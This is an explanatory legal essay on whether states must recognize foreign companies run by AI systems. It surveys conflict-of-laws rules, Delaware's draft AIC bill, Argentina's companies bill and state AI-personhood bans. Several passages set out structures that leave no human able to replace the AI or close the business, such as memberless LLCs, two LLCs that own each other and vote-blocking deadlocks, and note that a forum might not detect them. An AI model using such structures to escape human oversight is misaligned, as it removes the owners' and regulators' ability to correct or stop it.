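# Recognizing foreign companies controlled by AI: conflict-of-laws rules and their limits

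## What it means to recognize a foreign company

A company is a legal person, meaning an entity other than a human being that can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. A state recognizes a company from another state when it accepts that the company is a legal person. Ordinary companies are recognized almost automatically, so a Delaware corporation can rent an office in Ohio without anyone questioning its legal status. Recognition has become less routine because American lawmakers are now drafting some bills that would let an AI system run a company and others that would forbid AI systems to own property or hold company office. An AI-run company that is lawful in one state could easily have assets in another state that forbids such companies. A dispute over whether to recognize it would then be governed by the conflict of laws (or private international law), the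 rules courts use to handle cases that involve more than one legal system.

According to Onogi (2016), in *Are the Japanese Regulations on Pseudo-Foreign Companies Compatible with the Treaty*, a business entity becomes a legal person only when some law grants it that status. Doing business together, even for decades, is not enough. Founders usually obtain the status by filing a charter, which states the company's name and basic terms, with a public office. Once the filing takes effect, the company itself can own property, such as a delivery van. Its creditors can take the van but normally not the founders' houses, because the founders have limited liability. The company also continues to exist when a founder dies or sells their share.

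All of this happens under one state's law. *Foreign Corporation Laws* quotes Joseph Story's statement that the laws of one country "can have no intrinsic force" outside it, and his 1834 treatise fixed that idea in American legal thinking. Delaware's filing office can create a company under Delaware law, but it cannot order a judge in Munich to treat that company as existing. A judge who does so is following a rule that binds the judge.

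A company that does business abroad needs other states to recognize its legal existence. Reindl (1990) writes in *Companies in the European Community* that a company in a modern market must be able to acquire property, use the courts, open branches and generally do business where it likes. A company with no legal existence in the forum (the state whose court is deciding the case) might deliver goods there and have no standing to sue for the price. European states were more restrictive during a protectionist period of the nineteenth century, when, Reindl writes, an association got legal personality by grant of the sovereign. States later relaxed their approach, and they now generally accept the personality that another state has conferred.

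A forum that recognizes a foreign company gives local effect to a status the company already has elsewhere, which need not imply approval. *Conflict-of-Laws Rules by Treaty* distinguishes this from recognition of a new state or government, which it describes as expressing a value judgment.

### Five questions inside one

"Can this company operate here?" sounds like a single question, but it contains at least five:

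- Does the company exist here as a legal person?
- Which law governs relations among the company, its owners and its managers?
- May it carry on business here?
- May it own this particular asset?
- Who answers for its debts?

Suppose Paintco, a Delaware corporation owned and run by humans, starts selling house paint in a neighboring state, where a builder accepts a delivery and refuses to pay. When Paintco sues, the court has to accept that Paintco exists as a legal person. Reindl notes that in American law the existence of a corporation created by another state is never in question, and that the only dispute is over how far local law may govern its internal affairs.

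If a shareholder accused Paintco's directors of enriching themselves, the same court would apply Delaware law. Doré (2014) explains in *Déjà Vu All Over Again* that American courts apply the law of the place of organization to shareholder voting, the duties of management and similar matters, even where another state has a closer connection to the dispute.

Recognizing a company is different from permitting it to do business. Doré writes that a corporation with a sufficient presence in another state must register there as a foreign corporation, and that its home state's law still governs its internal affairs after it registers. So if Paintco opens a depot without registering, the forum can object to the depot without denying that Paintco exists. Similarly, if the forum bars every company, local or foreign, from owning farmland, Paintco cannot buy a farm there, but it can still own its vans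 and collect from the builder.

If one of Paintco's vans hits a cyclist, the ordinary choice-of-law rules for accidents determine which law governs Paintco's liability, just as they would if a human owned the van. Whether the cyclist can also recover damages from the shareholders is a separate question about limited liability.

Two international texts divide the subject in much the same way. Neither binds any state, but they are useful evidence of how specialists have thought about it. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) is an intergovernmental body that drafts treaties. Under Article 1 of HCCH's *Convention Concerning the Recognition of the Legal Personality of Foreign Companies* (1956), recognition is automatic for a company with its registered seat in the treaty state where it completed its formalities. The company's personality must include at least the capacity to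 go to court, own property and make contracts. Article 5 lets the recognizing state regulate the extent of the company's capacity to own property on its territory. Article 7 leaves permanent business activity to local law, and Article 8 adds an exception for public policy. The treaty needed five ratifications to enter into force, and HCCH's *Status table* lists three contracting parties.

The other text, the Institut de Droit International's *Companies in Private International Law* (1965), is a resolution by a learned society of international lawyers that recommends rules to states. It too leaves the conditions for carrying on business to local law, and to protect creditors it would let a forum demand financial security from a foreign company with a local place of business. It gives the forum less room than the treaty does to restrict property rights. A recognized company has every right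 that its own law gives it, except rights that the forum denies to foreign nationals in general or to its own companies "of a corresponding type". Paintco would lose the farm under either text, because the ban also covers local companies. The treaty would seem to allow a ban aimed only at Delaware companies, while the resolution would seem to prohibit it.

That comparison is awkward for an AI-run company. Its corresponding type could be the local limited liability company, which may own a warehouse, or a local company with an AI manager, which the forum does not allow. The resolution does not settle which, and its drafters had no reason to consider the question.

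The five questions are also not fully independent. Paintco's case shows that recognizing a company's existence settles little about the other questions, but as Reindl observes, none of them can arise if the law treats the company as nonexistent. Courts have sometimes softened the effect of nonrecognition. Von Hein (2012), in *Company Law (International)*, describes a 2002 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a foreign corporation that had moved its headquarters to Germany as a partnership. The company could sue and be sued, but it lost limited liability.

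Specialists have disagreed about whether recognition should be a separate question. *Recognition of Foreign Companies and Bodies Corporate* (1980) treats recognition itself and the law governing the company as two aspects of the problem. According to Reindl, the prevailing European view was that one law decides everything about a company, including whether it exists, so no separate act of recognition is needed. Reindl also cites a dissenter, Grossfeld, who pointed out that some national laws still provided for one.

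For AI-run companies, the separation seems worth keeping. A state that objects to an AI system controlling a warehouse may still want a visitor who is injured there to be able to sue the company. The 1956 treaty leaves states much freedom over property, but it requires that a recognized company be able to sue and be sued in every case.

### How a conflict-of-laws rule works

A conflict-of-laws rule selects the legal system whose rules will decide a dispute. The court first identifies the issue, then applies a connecting factor, which is a fact that ties the issue to a place. Siehr (2012), in *Connecting Factors (PIL)*, gives the example of maintenance payments, where the factor may be a person's habitual residence. If that person lives in France, French law governs the payments. For the existence of a company, the factor is usually either the place of formation (the incorporation rule) or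 the place of actual management (the real-seat rule). Under Article 14 of the 1965 resolution, however, a court can set aside the law it has selected if the result would be "clearly incompatible with the public policy of the forum".

The law that governs an issue depends largely on how the court labels the issue, because different labels lead to different connecting factors. According to Max-EuP (2012), an encyclopedia of European private law, the prevailing opinion is that the court takes its labels from the law of the forum. The choice can be hard. Von Hein reports that German lawyers have variously proposed placing liability for destroying a limited company's ability to exist under company law, tort law and insolvency law. Lawyers could disagree in the same way about a ban on AI managers. If the ban is a rule about how companies organize themselves, a forum that follows the incorporation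 rule would ordinarily leave the matter to the state of formation. If it is a rule about how anyone may do business on the forum's territory, it applies to local and foreign companies alike. Even if the state of formation provides by statute that its own law governs, a court elsewhere still starts from its own rules.

A foreign company is one formed under the law of another state, so a Delaware corporation is foreign in Ohio, and so is a German one. It doesn't matter where the staff work or who holds the shares. Doré uses "pseudo-foreign" for a corporation that has its principal place of business in one state and its charter from another, and adds that many Delaware corporations fit the description. Open Casebook's *Choice of Law* recounts how New York, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, prohibited its corporations from owning stock in other corporations. Corporations responded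 by taking New Jersey charters, which they could do without moving people or assets. A ban on AI-run companies could prompt the same response, if residents of the state with the ban can form one in another state and operate it at home as a foreign company.

### Two test companies

Two more invented companies make the problem concrete. Each comes from a state whose law permits it, and each has its paperwork in order.

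An AI agent runs the AI-managed company, signing contracts, paying suppliers and deciding what to buy without routine human supervision. The company's sole member (its owner) is an ordinary company whose shares belong to humans. The member can wind up the business and is not liable for its debts merely because it is the member. The AI-managed company is modeled on the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) in a draft bill of the Delaware House of Representatives, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026).

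An AI system also runs the ownerless company, but the company has no member, and no human owns it directly or indirectly. It keeps its profits, and no owner can replace the AI system or close the business. An AIC could not last in this form because the Delaware draft dissolves an AIC that has no member, so the ownerless company has to be formed under some other body of law.

Each company holds a warehouse, a bank account and a trademark in the forum. The forum bars AI systems from owning property or holding company office. This rule is modeled on the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill that would bar AI systems from owning real estate, financial accounts and intellectual property, among other things.

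May that forum refuse to recognize either company, and if not, what can it do short of refusal? There is probably no single answer. Each company owns its warehouse and the AI system does not, so a ban on AI ownership does not obviously apply to either. The ban on AI managers comes closer to applying, since an AI system runs both companies, but a court looking for humans behind the assets would find them in the AI-managed company and might find none in the ownerless one.

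The assets also differ. The warehouse is in the forum, and courts ordinarily apply the law of the place where land lies to decide who can own it. A bank account is a contractual claim against a bank, while the forum itself grants a trademark registration. The kind of dispute matters too. A court could let the ownerless company sue the bank for its money but refuse to enter it in the land register as owner of the warehouse.

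## How a company can lawfully come under the control of an AI

An AI system can run a company without being a legal person itself, as long as there is some legal way to tell which acts count as the company's own. In a traditional corporation, these are the acts of the board of directors and the people it appoints. A limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible American form, largely defines them in its operating agreement, a private contract about who decides what. In *Business Law Beyond Business*, the law professor Shawn Bayern argues that such an agreement can direct an LLC with no appointed human in between. He gives the example of a dog, which could control an LLC if the agreement specified conditions that the dog could trigger.

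The AI-managed company needs little more than this, since humans still own it through its member. The ownerless company must also lose its owners and continue to exist without them.

### A company with no members

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how an LLC might do so in four steps:

1. A human founder files the formation papers with a state and becomes the LLC's only member.
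2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the hardware the system runs on and any intellectual property covering it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

If the system orders server space, the LLC is the customer and owes the bill. Bayern claims only basic legal capacities for the company, such as owning property, making contracts and suing, and leaves constitutional rights aside. Regulators and courts keep their ordinary powers over the company. The software can be simple, such as a program that brokers cloud storage.

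The first three steps are fairly conventional. Single-member LLCs are common, and LLCs routinely own property. Bayern argues that an agreement to follow a program is specific enough to enforce, since courts enforce much vaguer contracts. The main dispute is over the fourth step, because LLC statutes normally dissolve a company that has lost its last member.

Bayern relies mainly on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), a model statute on which Florida, Washington, Wyoming and other states have based their LLC laws. Section 701(a)(3) dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern concludes that the founder can write a different period into the operating agreement before leaving, because the 90-day rule is not on RULLCA's list of rules that an agreement may not change. New York's LLC Law, in section 701(a)(4), allows 180 days or another period set in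 the operating agreement. Virginia's statute lets an LLC form without members and sets no default deadline for admitting one.

### The objections

Bayern's main critic, Matthew Scherer, argues that an LLC with no members is no longer an LLC, because New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". Bayern points out that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that New York's section on dissolution expressly provides for a period without members. Scherer also argues that under RULLCA either members or managers must run an LLC. Bayern replies that RULLCA defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so the term "member-managed" adds no requirement of its own.

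Bayern seems to have the stronger argument about definitions, but it is less clear that a permitted gap in membership can last forever. The provisions he cites have more modest uses, such as the "shelf" LLC that a lawyer forms in advance and keeps for a future client, and Bayern accepts that a shelf company differs from one that software operates. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, an article on American, German, Swiss and British law, Bayern, Burri and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy would turn rules for a temporary situation into a permanent arrangement. A judge could accept that the founder may extend the 90 days and still object to an extension with no end.

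As a fallback, Bayern argues that dissolution does not immediately end a company's existence. A dissolved LLC can still sue, defend lawsuits and sell property while someone winds up its affairs. That can take years, and the person doing it need not be a member. This would help the ownerless company collect its bank balance or sell its warehouse, but it is poorly suited to an AI system meant to stay in business, because a dissolved company continues only to wind up its affairs.

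Scherer's broader objection is that courts would find the result absurd and refuse to allow it. Bayern responds with an example in which a robot-controlled LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover who controls the LLC and sue. Bayern asks what legal wrong they have suffered, and whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money too. He also notes that lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a dubious loophole. If software-run companies cause harm, he would have the law deal with that harm directly.

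The example is persuasive about neighbors, but a dispute over recognition could also arise if the ownerless company sued its bank in the forum for the money in its account. The bank would already be a party and would have an obvious reason to argue that the company dissolved when its last member left. The court would then have to interpret the LLC statute of the state of formation before it reached any question about its own attitude to AI. Bayern also accepts that the state of formation could seek to dissolve such a company. He cites no decision upholding a permanently memberless LLC under software control, so his reading of the statutes remains untested.

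A more practical objection is that a company needs humans to sign its filings and respond to lawsuits, which it loses by default if it ignores them. Bayern suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer from the start, with power only to defend the company against lawsuits, or that the system could have instructions for hiring one. This seems workable in principle, because a company that can make contracts can hire a human agent without making that person an owner, but it fails where the law requires a member to sign.

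### Keeping members who have no power

A founder who doubts the fourth step can get much the same result without it. In one of Bayern's alternatives, the founder forms two LLCs, each with an operating agreement that defers to software. The founder makes each LLC a member of the other, then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, so the rule that dissolves memberless companies does not apply, yet no human owns either one. Delaware's corporation statute prevents shares from voting in such circular arrangements, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule, and the scheme doesn't require either LLC to vote.

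Another alternative keeps human members but makes it nearly impossible for them to interfere. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 scattered members, mostly strangers, whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder pays 20 of them to promise to vote no. That leaves at most 980 yes votes, so no change can pass while the 20 keep their promise. A few humans who like the project could achieve the same result more simply by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere. Courts can dissolve a deadlocked LLC, but Bayern notes that they rarely do.

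These variants make it hard to draw a line by counting members. The 1,000-member company has many human owners on paper but is about as free of human control as the memberless one. The forum might not notice the arrangement, because operating agreements are generally private and RULLCA requires companies to publicly file only basic details, such as their name, address and registered agent. Bayern adds that a promoter willing to lie could name a false member.

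### Where the law requires a human director

Other company forms require a human in at least one office. Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. As Bayern and colleagues explain, Britain's Companies Act 2006 lets another company serve as a director, but section 155 requires at least one director to be a natural person. In Germany, only natural persons can be directors of a limited liability company (GmbH). Swiss corporations need at least one human director and at least one shareholder.

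The requirement is not universal even among American corporations. Section 7.32 of the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state legislatures, lets shareholders abolish the board by agreement. Britain's limited liability partnership (LLP) has no board. It needs two members, but both can be companies. Bayern and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to a partnership agreement that adopts an AI system's acts as the LLP's own.

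They are more doubtful about an LLP whose two members both withdraw. The statute makes a member personally liable for letting an LLP carry on for more than six months with fewer than two members, but here no member would be left to hold liable. A creditor could still ask a court to wind up the LLP. The LLP also could not file valid accounts, since members must authenticate them, and the registrar could eventually strike it off. In Britain, then, the need for a human signatory may be enough to defeat the memberless version, though only slowly.

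Since 1915, German lawyers have debated whether a GmbH can exist without members. The prevailing view is that it can do so only for a transitional period. One objection has been that such a company lacks a body capable of making decisions. Bayern and colleagues suggest that an AI system could make them, but the rule that directors must be human would still be an obstacle.

A company with a human director may still be controlled by an AI system. According to the same article, Swiss law does not prohibit companies from letting an autonomous system make management decisions. A director could leave everything to the system, perhaps with a promise from the shareholder to cover any resulting liability. Courts might then hold the director responsible for the system's decisions as if the director had made them. The rule requiring a human director reliably provides someone to sue, but a forum that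 objects to AI control itself could still find an AI system in charge of a company whose officers are all human.

A Swiss foundation is a fund dedicated to a purpose. It never has members or owners, but it needs human trustees, normally at least three, and a public authority supervises it. Company-like bodies without owners therefore already exist, but the ownerless company is unusual because it also has no human in charge.

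### Delaware's draft

A bill that the Delaware House of Representatives drafted in June 2026 would create a form of company, the AIC, whose manager must be an AI agent. The bill defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions toward predetermined goals. If an AIC lost its manager, its member would run it temporarily and have 30 days to appoint another AI agent. A court could dissolve an AIC that had gone 30 days without a manager.

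Each AIC has one member, which can be a human being or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. But the draft allows AICs only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with exemptions from some ordinary rules. Only entities organized in Delaware can apply, and a successful applicant must serve as the AIC's member, so an individual who wanted an AIC would first have to form a company to own it.

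The member must put in enough cash or liquid securities to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". The company must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its line of business. Its total assets must also exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or near-cash. If that minimum were $100,000, an AIC with $400,000 of debts would need more than $500,000 in assets, at least $100,000 of it liquid.

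As long as the AIC is adequately capitalized, limited liability also protects the member against the argument that the AIC was just its instrument or agent. Even then, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

Another clause, which could matter more to creditors, requires the member to add capital as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and lets a creditor enforce that duty. Read literally, the clause makes the member cover any debts the AI agent runs up beyond the company's assets, and the draft sets no ceiling on these contributions. A court might read it more narrowly, since a duty to cover every shortfall would leave little of the member's limited liability.

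Humans keep other powers besides the member's right to dissolve the AIC. The member must designate a human representative, and an applicant must swear that it has the technical ability to shut the AI agent down. Only the member can sue in the AIC's name to enforce the company's rights. The text is stricter on this point than two of its promoters, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), describe it in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They write that an AIC can sue at the agent's direction. If the AI-managed company sued its bank in the forum, its member would have made the decision to sue.

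The sandbox would last 30 months from its start date, and each participant would have 24 months to complete its test. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Participants would have to wind down their tests, but the draft does not list the end of a test among the events that dissolve an AIC. If an AIC still held a warehouse in another state after the act expired, it would be unclear which law kept the AIC in existence.

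The sandbox's stated purpose is to give participants limited access to the market in Delaware, although an AIC's general powers have no territorial limit. The draft applies Delaware law to an AIC's internal affairs and lets the sandbox's committee make agreements with other regulators about operating outside Delaware.

John Nay, founder of the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue that prohibition is unlikely to work and that a legal form gives injured people a defined target for their claims. They say that several states don't clearly bar a company run by an AI agent with no human in charge. This claim is weaker than Bayern's, since the lack of a clear prohibition doesn't establish that such a company is valid. Both have a stake in the proposal, because Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework and the Secretary of State would chair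 the committee that admits applicants.

The AIC does not yet exist in law. Quinn (2026) reported on November 19, in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, that the proposal was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the General Assembly.

### Could software run the member?

The draft prohibits one AIC from being the member of another, which blocks the most obvious way to put one AI-run company under another. But it does not require humans to own or manage the member. If the member were a Delaware corporation, it would have human directors. An ordinary Delaware LLC need not have any, and its operating agreement could require it to defer to software in the way Bayern describes. Delaware's LLC statute declares a policy of giving "maximum effect" to freedom of contract, which would help the founder defend such an agreement.

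A memberless LLC would be a risky choice as the AIC's member. If it dissolved, it would automatically cease to be a member, and the AIC would dissolve as well. Two LLCs that own each other would avoid this problem. One of them could become the AIC's member, giving the AIC a formal owner but no human owner at any level.

This arrangement seems to fit the draft's definition of a member, but the committee's approval would be difficult to get. An applicant has to disclose the legal history of its key personnel, name a human contact and show that it has an adequate plan for ending the test. The committee can refuse the application, and the applicant cannot appeal. So while the sandbox lasts, the committee's discretion is the main safeguard keeping humans behind an AIC. A permanent statute with the same definition but no committee would seem to allow the arrangement.

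### Argentina's bill

On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the companies law in force since 1972. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, the bill would let companies declare themselves automated. It would separately create a new kind of company for DAOs (decentralized autonomous organizations), which govern themselves wholly or partly through software on a blockchain. Press accounts have tended to confuse the two provisions.

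Article 14 of Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), the government's draft text, allows a company of any type to operate as an automated company. Such a company conducts its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. It must state this in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for damage that its systems cause. Unlike the Delaware draft, Article 14 does not require minimum capital, supervision or an end date.

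For automated companies, the text of Argentina's draft bill does not support the claim in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) that AI agents could own and operate a company with no shareholders. Article 1 defines a company as one or more persons who commit contributions to a business, and Article 10 requires the charter to identify the members, whether they are humans or legal persons. An AI system is neither, and Article 14 does not change that.

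An automated company need not have a human as its direct shareholder. Another company can own it, and Article 24 lets single-member companies own other single-member companies. The article does not settle whether such a chain could form a ring like Bayern's two LLCs. But Article 20 prohibits hidden members and people who merely lend their names, so a founder who installed a straw owner would break the law. A court could also hold members or controllers responsible if they used the company to break the law or to frustrate the rights of others.

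Under this bill, the DAO form has stricter rules on human involvement, although it sounds more autonomous. Its ownership units are digital tokens, and software carries out much of its governance. But Article 260 requires human administrators, whose appointment goes on the public register, and the company must have a way of identifying its token holders. Stanciuc also cites legal analyses that conclude a DAO needs a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for obligations at formation. The promoter's liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered.

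The bill has moved slowly. Muñoz's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026) reports that the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended it before a Senate committee in June and met objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. It then stalled until August, when the governing party revived the committee debate, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026). La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports that specialists gave the committee conflicting views that month. A competing bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also provide for automated companies but require every company to have at least one identifiable, responsible human.

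Wyoming and the Marshall Islands already let DAOs register as LLCs, and Vermont lets an LLC use blockchain technology for all or part of its governance. These laws allow companies to be run through software, but they do not by themselves make an AI system the owner. A DAO whose human token holders vote on its decisions is not AI-controlled in the sense that matters here.

### Which form fits which company

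The AIC exactly fits the description of an AI-managed company, but a founder does not have to wait for Delaware to act. An ordinary LLC could have the same structure today if its sole member were a human-owned company and its operating agreement left the business to an AI agent. Bayern considers this arrangement fragile because a sole member can normally rewrite the agreement and take the profits, but that is reassuring for a forum worried about AI control. An Argentine automated company with human shareholders would closely resemble this arrangement if an AI agent made the management decisions as well as doing the work.

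Only Bayern's memberless LLC, formed in a state such as Virginia or one that has adopted RULLCA, is an ownerless company. The paired LLCs come very close, since no human owns them directly or indirectly, but each has the other as a member. They are also probably safer under the law of the state of formation. A court asked to recognize a memberless LLC could first ask whether that state's law still treats it as a company. If the law did not, the court would have nothing to recognize and could avoid the conflict-of-laws question. It would be less likely to avoid that question with the paired LLCs.

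## What the bans on AI ownership say and how far they reach

If a company is validly formed under the law of its own state, a court elsewhere would have to interpret the forum's ban to decide whether it covers that company. Idaho, Utah, North Dakota and Tennessee have enacted laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. Bills in Ohio and Missouri would also bar AI systems from owning property and holding office in companies.

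### Ohio's House Bill 469

Representative Thad Claggett introduced the Ohio General Assembly's House Bill 469 in September 2025. Four of its provisions matter most here:

- Section 1357.02 declares AI systems nonsentient and forbids granting them the status of a person or any form of legal personhood.
- Section 1357.04 bars AI systems from serving as officer, director or manager, or in a similar role, in "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity". Any such appointment is void.
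- Section 1357.05(A) denies AI systems recognition as legal entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, including real estate, financial accounts and intellectual property.
- Section 1357.05(B) takes the assets that an AI system generates or manages, or that are otherwise associated with it, and attributes them to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system.

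Claggett says in the Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* that he wants courts to hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

The bill defines AI broadly enough to cover any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, even if the software only follows fixed rules. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University pointed out that spellcheck and GPS navigation would qualify. The simple cloud-storage broker that Bayern imagines running an LLC would probably qualify too. Claggett has promised to tighten the definition.

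The bill is not law. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last on November 13, 2025, and the House's *Technology and Innovation* committee page showed no further step by August 2026. If the bill does not pass by the end of December 2026, when the two-year General Assembly ends, it lapses and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

### Granting personhood and recognizing it

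Delaware grants legal personality to a Delaware company, and Ohio merely recognizes it. A statute that forbids only granting personhood to AI systems therefore leaves room for a court to recognize a status that another state has granted.

Under the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), a governmental entity may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence. The statute expressly defines governmental entities to include courts, and defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals. A Utah court therefore could not recognize an AI system itself as a legal person, even if another country had made it one.

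But neither test company is an AI system, and companies are not among the ten other categories on Utah's list, which include plants, weather and astronomical objects. To apply the statute to the ownerless company, a court would have to treat the company as the AI system, and there is little reason in the text to do so. The statute also binds only public bodies, so it would not stop a bank from opening an account for an AI-run company.

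Utah's law may not survive in its present form. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reported in June that the case was still pending.

The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that artificial intelligence, among other things, "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Because the law forbids only granting personhood, an Idaho court could arguably recognize a status conferred abroad without violating it. The words "in the state of Idaho" support the opposite argument, since an AI system that could sue and own land there would in practice have personhood there.

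A second sentence in the Idaho statute preserves the legal status of any corporation or other business entity that Idaho law recognized before July 1, 2022. It is unclear whether this protects only companies that already existed by then or every type of company that Idaho law already accepted. On the first reading, a company formed in 2026 would not be protected, but it would need protection only if it were itself artificial intelligence or an inanimate object, and it is hard to see how a company could be either.

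Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reports that the scholar Linda Halsey wants Idaho to repeal the ban because it conflicts with the corporate personhood of companies operated through AI. The ban and corporate personhood are in tension as policy, but the statute's wording allows both, because it denies personhood to the software and does not affect the company's personhood.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* only changed the general definition of "person" in the state's code, which now includes organizations and excludes artificial intelligence. It does not forbid granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI. The current definitions, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, expressly count foreign corporations and LLCs as organizations. Both test companies are therefore persons in North Dakota, unless the context of a particular statute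 requires otherwise.

An earlier version of the bill from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly would have barred artificial intelligence, animals and corporations from being granted personhood "or any right personhood entails", but would have exempted existing companies. Under that version, a new AI-run company would have been no worse off than any other new corporation.

Tennessee did the same in 2026. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 849* (2025), records that the bill became law in April and that a "person" in the Tennessee Code no longer includes artificial intelligence, software or any type of machine. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites the appointment of AI chief executives as one reason for the bill. The statement also says, however, that corporations can still be persons, and defining "person" this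 way does not prohibit anyone from putting an AI system in charge of a corporation.

Such a definition can still have an indirect effect. If a state's LLC statute requires a manager to be a "person", defining that word to exclude AI stops a local LLC from naming an AI system as its manager. An LLC formed elsewhere is governed by the definition of a manager in the statute it was formed under.

The history of these laws gives a court little help in deciding how they apply to companies, because most of the debate was about animals and nature. According to Liebman, the sponsor of Idaho's law warned of orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. The Regulatory Review describes a Washington bill that followed a local vote to give a river legal rights. It also finds that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of 11 categories word for word.

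### Missouri and other proposals

Missouri has also considered a bill much closer to Ohio's. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that a Senate committee heard it in March. It was before a House committee on May 12, when NetChoice, a trade association, submitted *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026) in opposition.

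A text from the Missouri House of Representatives has bans on office and ownership that nearly match Ohio's. The Missouri Senate's *SCS SB 1012* would bar AI systems from company office and, unlike Ohio's bill, would also bar companies from authorizing them to exercise "final decision-making authority".

That phrase could affect the LLCs Bayern describes, whose operating agreements defer to software without appointing it to any office. A founder could try to get around it by having a human formally approve each decision. A court would then have to decide whether a human who approves everything is really making the final decision.

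Oklahoma came close to enacting a narrower law. The Regulatory Review reports that its House passed a bill against AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill tracker BillTrack50 marks it dead as of May 14. In HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), the sponsor says he will look for ways to revive some of his AI proposals.

Outside the United States, the human-director rules in Germany and Britain have some of the same effects as the bans, and Argentina's competing companies bill would too. The European Parliament stated in a 2020 resolution on civil liability that AI systems have no legal personality, but the resolution is not binding and does not address companies run by AI systems.

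### Holding title and exercising control

Suppose Ohio enacts House Bill 469 as introduced, and the AI-managed company holds the deed to a warehouse in Columbus. The AI agent does not own the warehouse, just as a human manager with power to sell a company's buildings does not own them. The ownerless company's software does not become an owner just because the company has no human owners. A ban on AI systems owning property or holding title to it therefore does not, as worded, apply to either company.

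The word "controlling" in section 1357.05(A) might extend the ban to an AI system that manages a company's property without owning it. An AI system that decides when to lease the company's warehouse and whom to pay from its bank account controls both in the everyday sense. But the section denies AI systems recognition as *legal entities capable of* controlling property, which suggests that the drafters meant control as a legal right that the AI system would hold for itself. A manager exercises the company's rights instead, and the company can treat an AI system's decisions as binding even if the system has no legal capacity of its own.

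*H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the office that analyzes bills for Ohio's legislature, however, gives slight support to a broader reading. Strohacker writes that AI systems may not be recognized as an "owner, controller, or title holder" of property, but omits the bill's words about legal entities. A court could rely on that omission, though a staff summary does not bind it.

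The broader reading would also forbid a human-run company from using a program that automatically moves its cash between accounts, because the definition of AI is so wide that the program would be "controlling" a financial account. The legislature probably did not mean to forbid that. A court could avoid this result by holding that software controls an account only when no human can override it, but the court would have to supply that limit itself.

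Other parts of the bill suggest that its drafters expected companies to own AI systems and operate through them. Its definition of an AI system's "owner" includes a corporation that deploys or operates the system. Section 1357.11 deals with shell companies by allowing claims against a parent company in certain cases, such as when someone has deliberately left an AI-related subsidiary short of capital. These provisions would make little sense if a company lost its property by relying on AI.

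The attribution rule in section 1357.05(B) has the widest wording, since it covers assets that an AI system merely manages, which would include the warehouse. The rule attributes those assets to the "person" responsible for the system, which can be any entity with legal personhood under Ohio law. If the AI-managed company deploys its own AI agent, the company may be the responsible person and would then still own the warehouse. The responsible person could also be the member that set up the company or the developer of the software, and the bill gives no order of priority among them.

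The attribution rule is circular when applied to the ownerless company. The company operates the AI system, so the assets belong to it if Ohio accepts it as a person, which is the question in dispute. A court would need to look for someone else, such as the founder, only after refusing recognition.

Section 1357.04 fits both companies better because it concerns who runs a company rather than who owns it. It prohibits the kind of manager that an AIC must have. A memberless LLC may have no one with the title of manager, but software that makes all its decisions probably serves in a "similar role". The section also declares such an appointment void, which fits the memberless LLC less well because the founder could argue that the operating agreement never appointed anyone.

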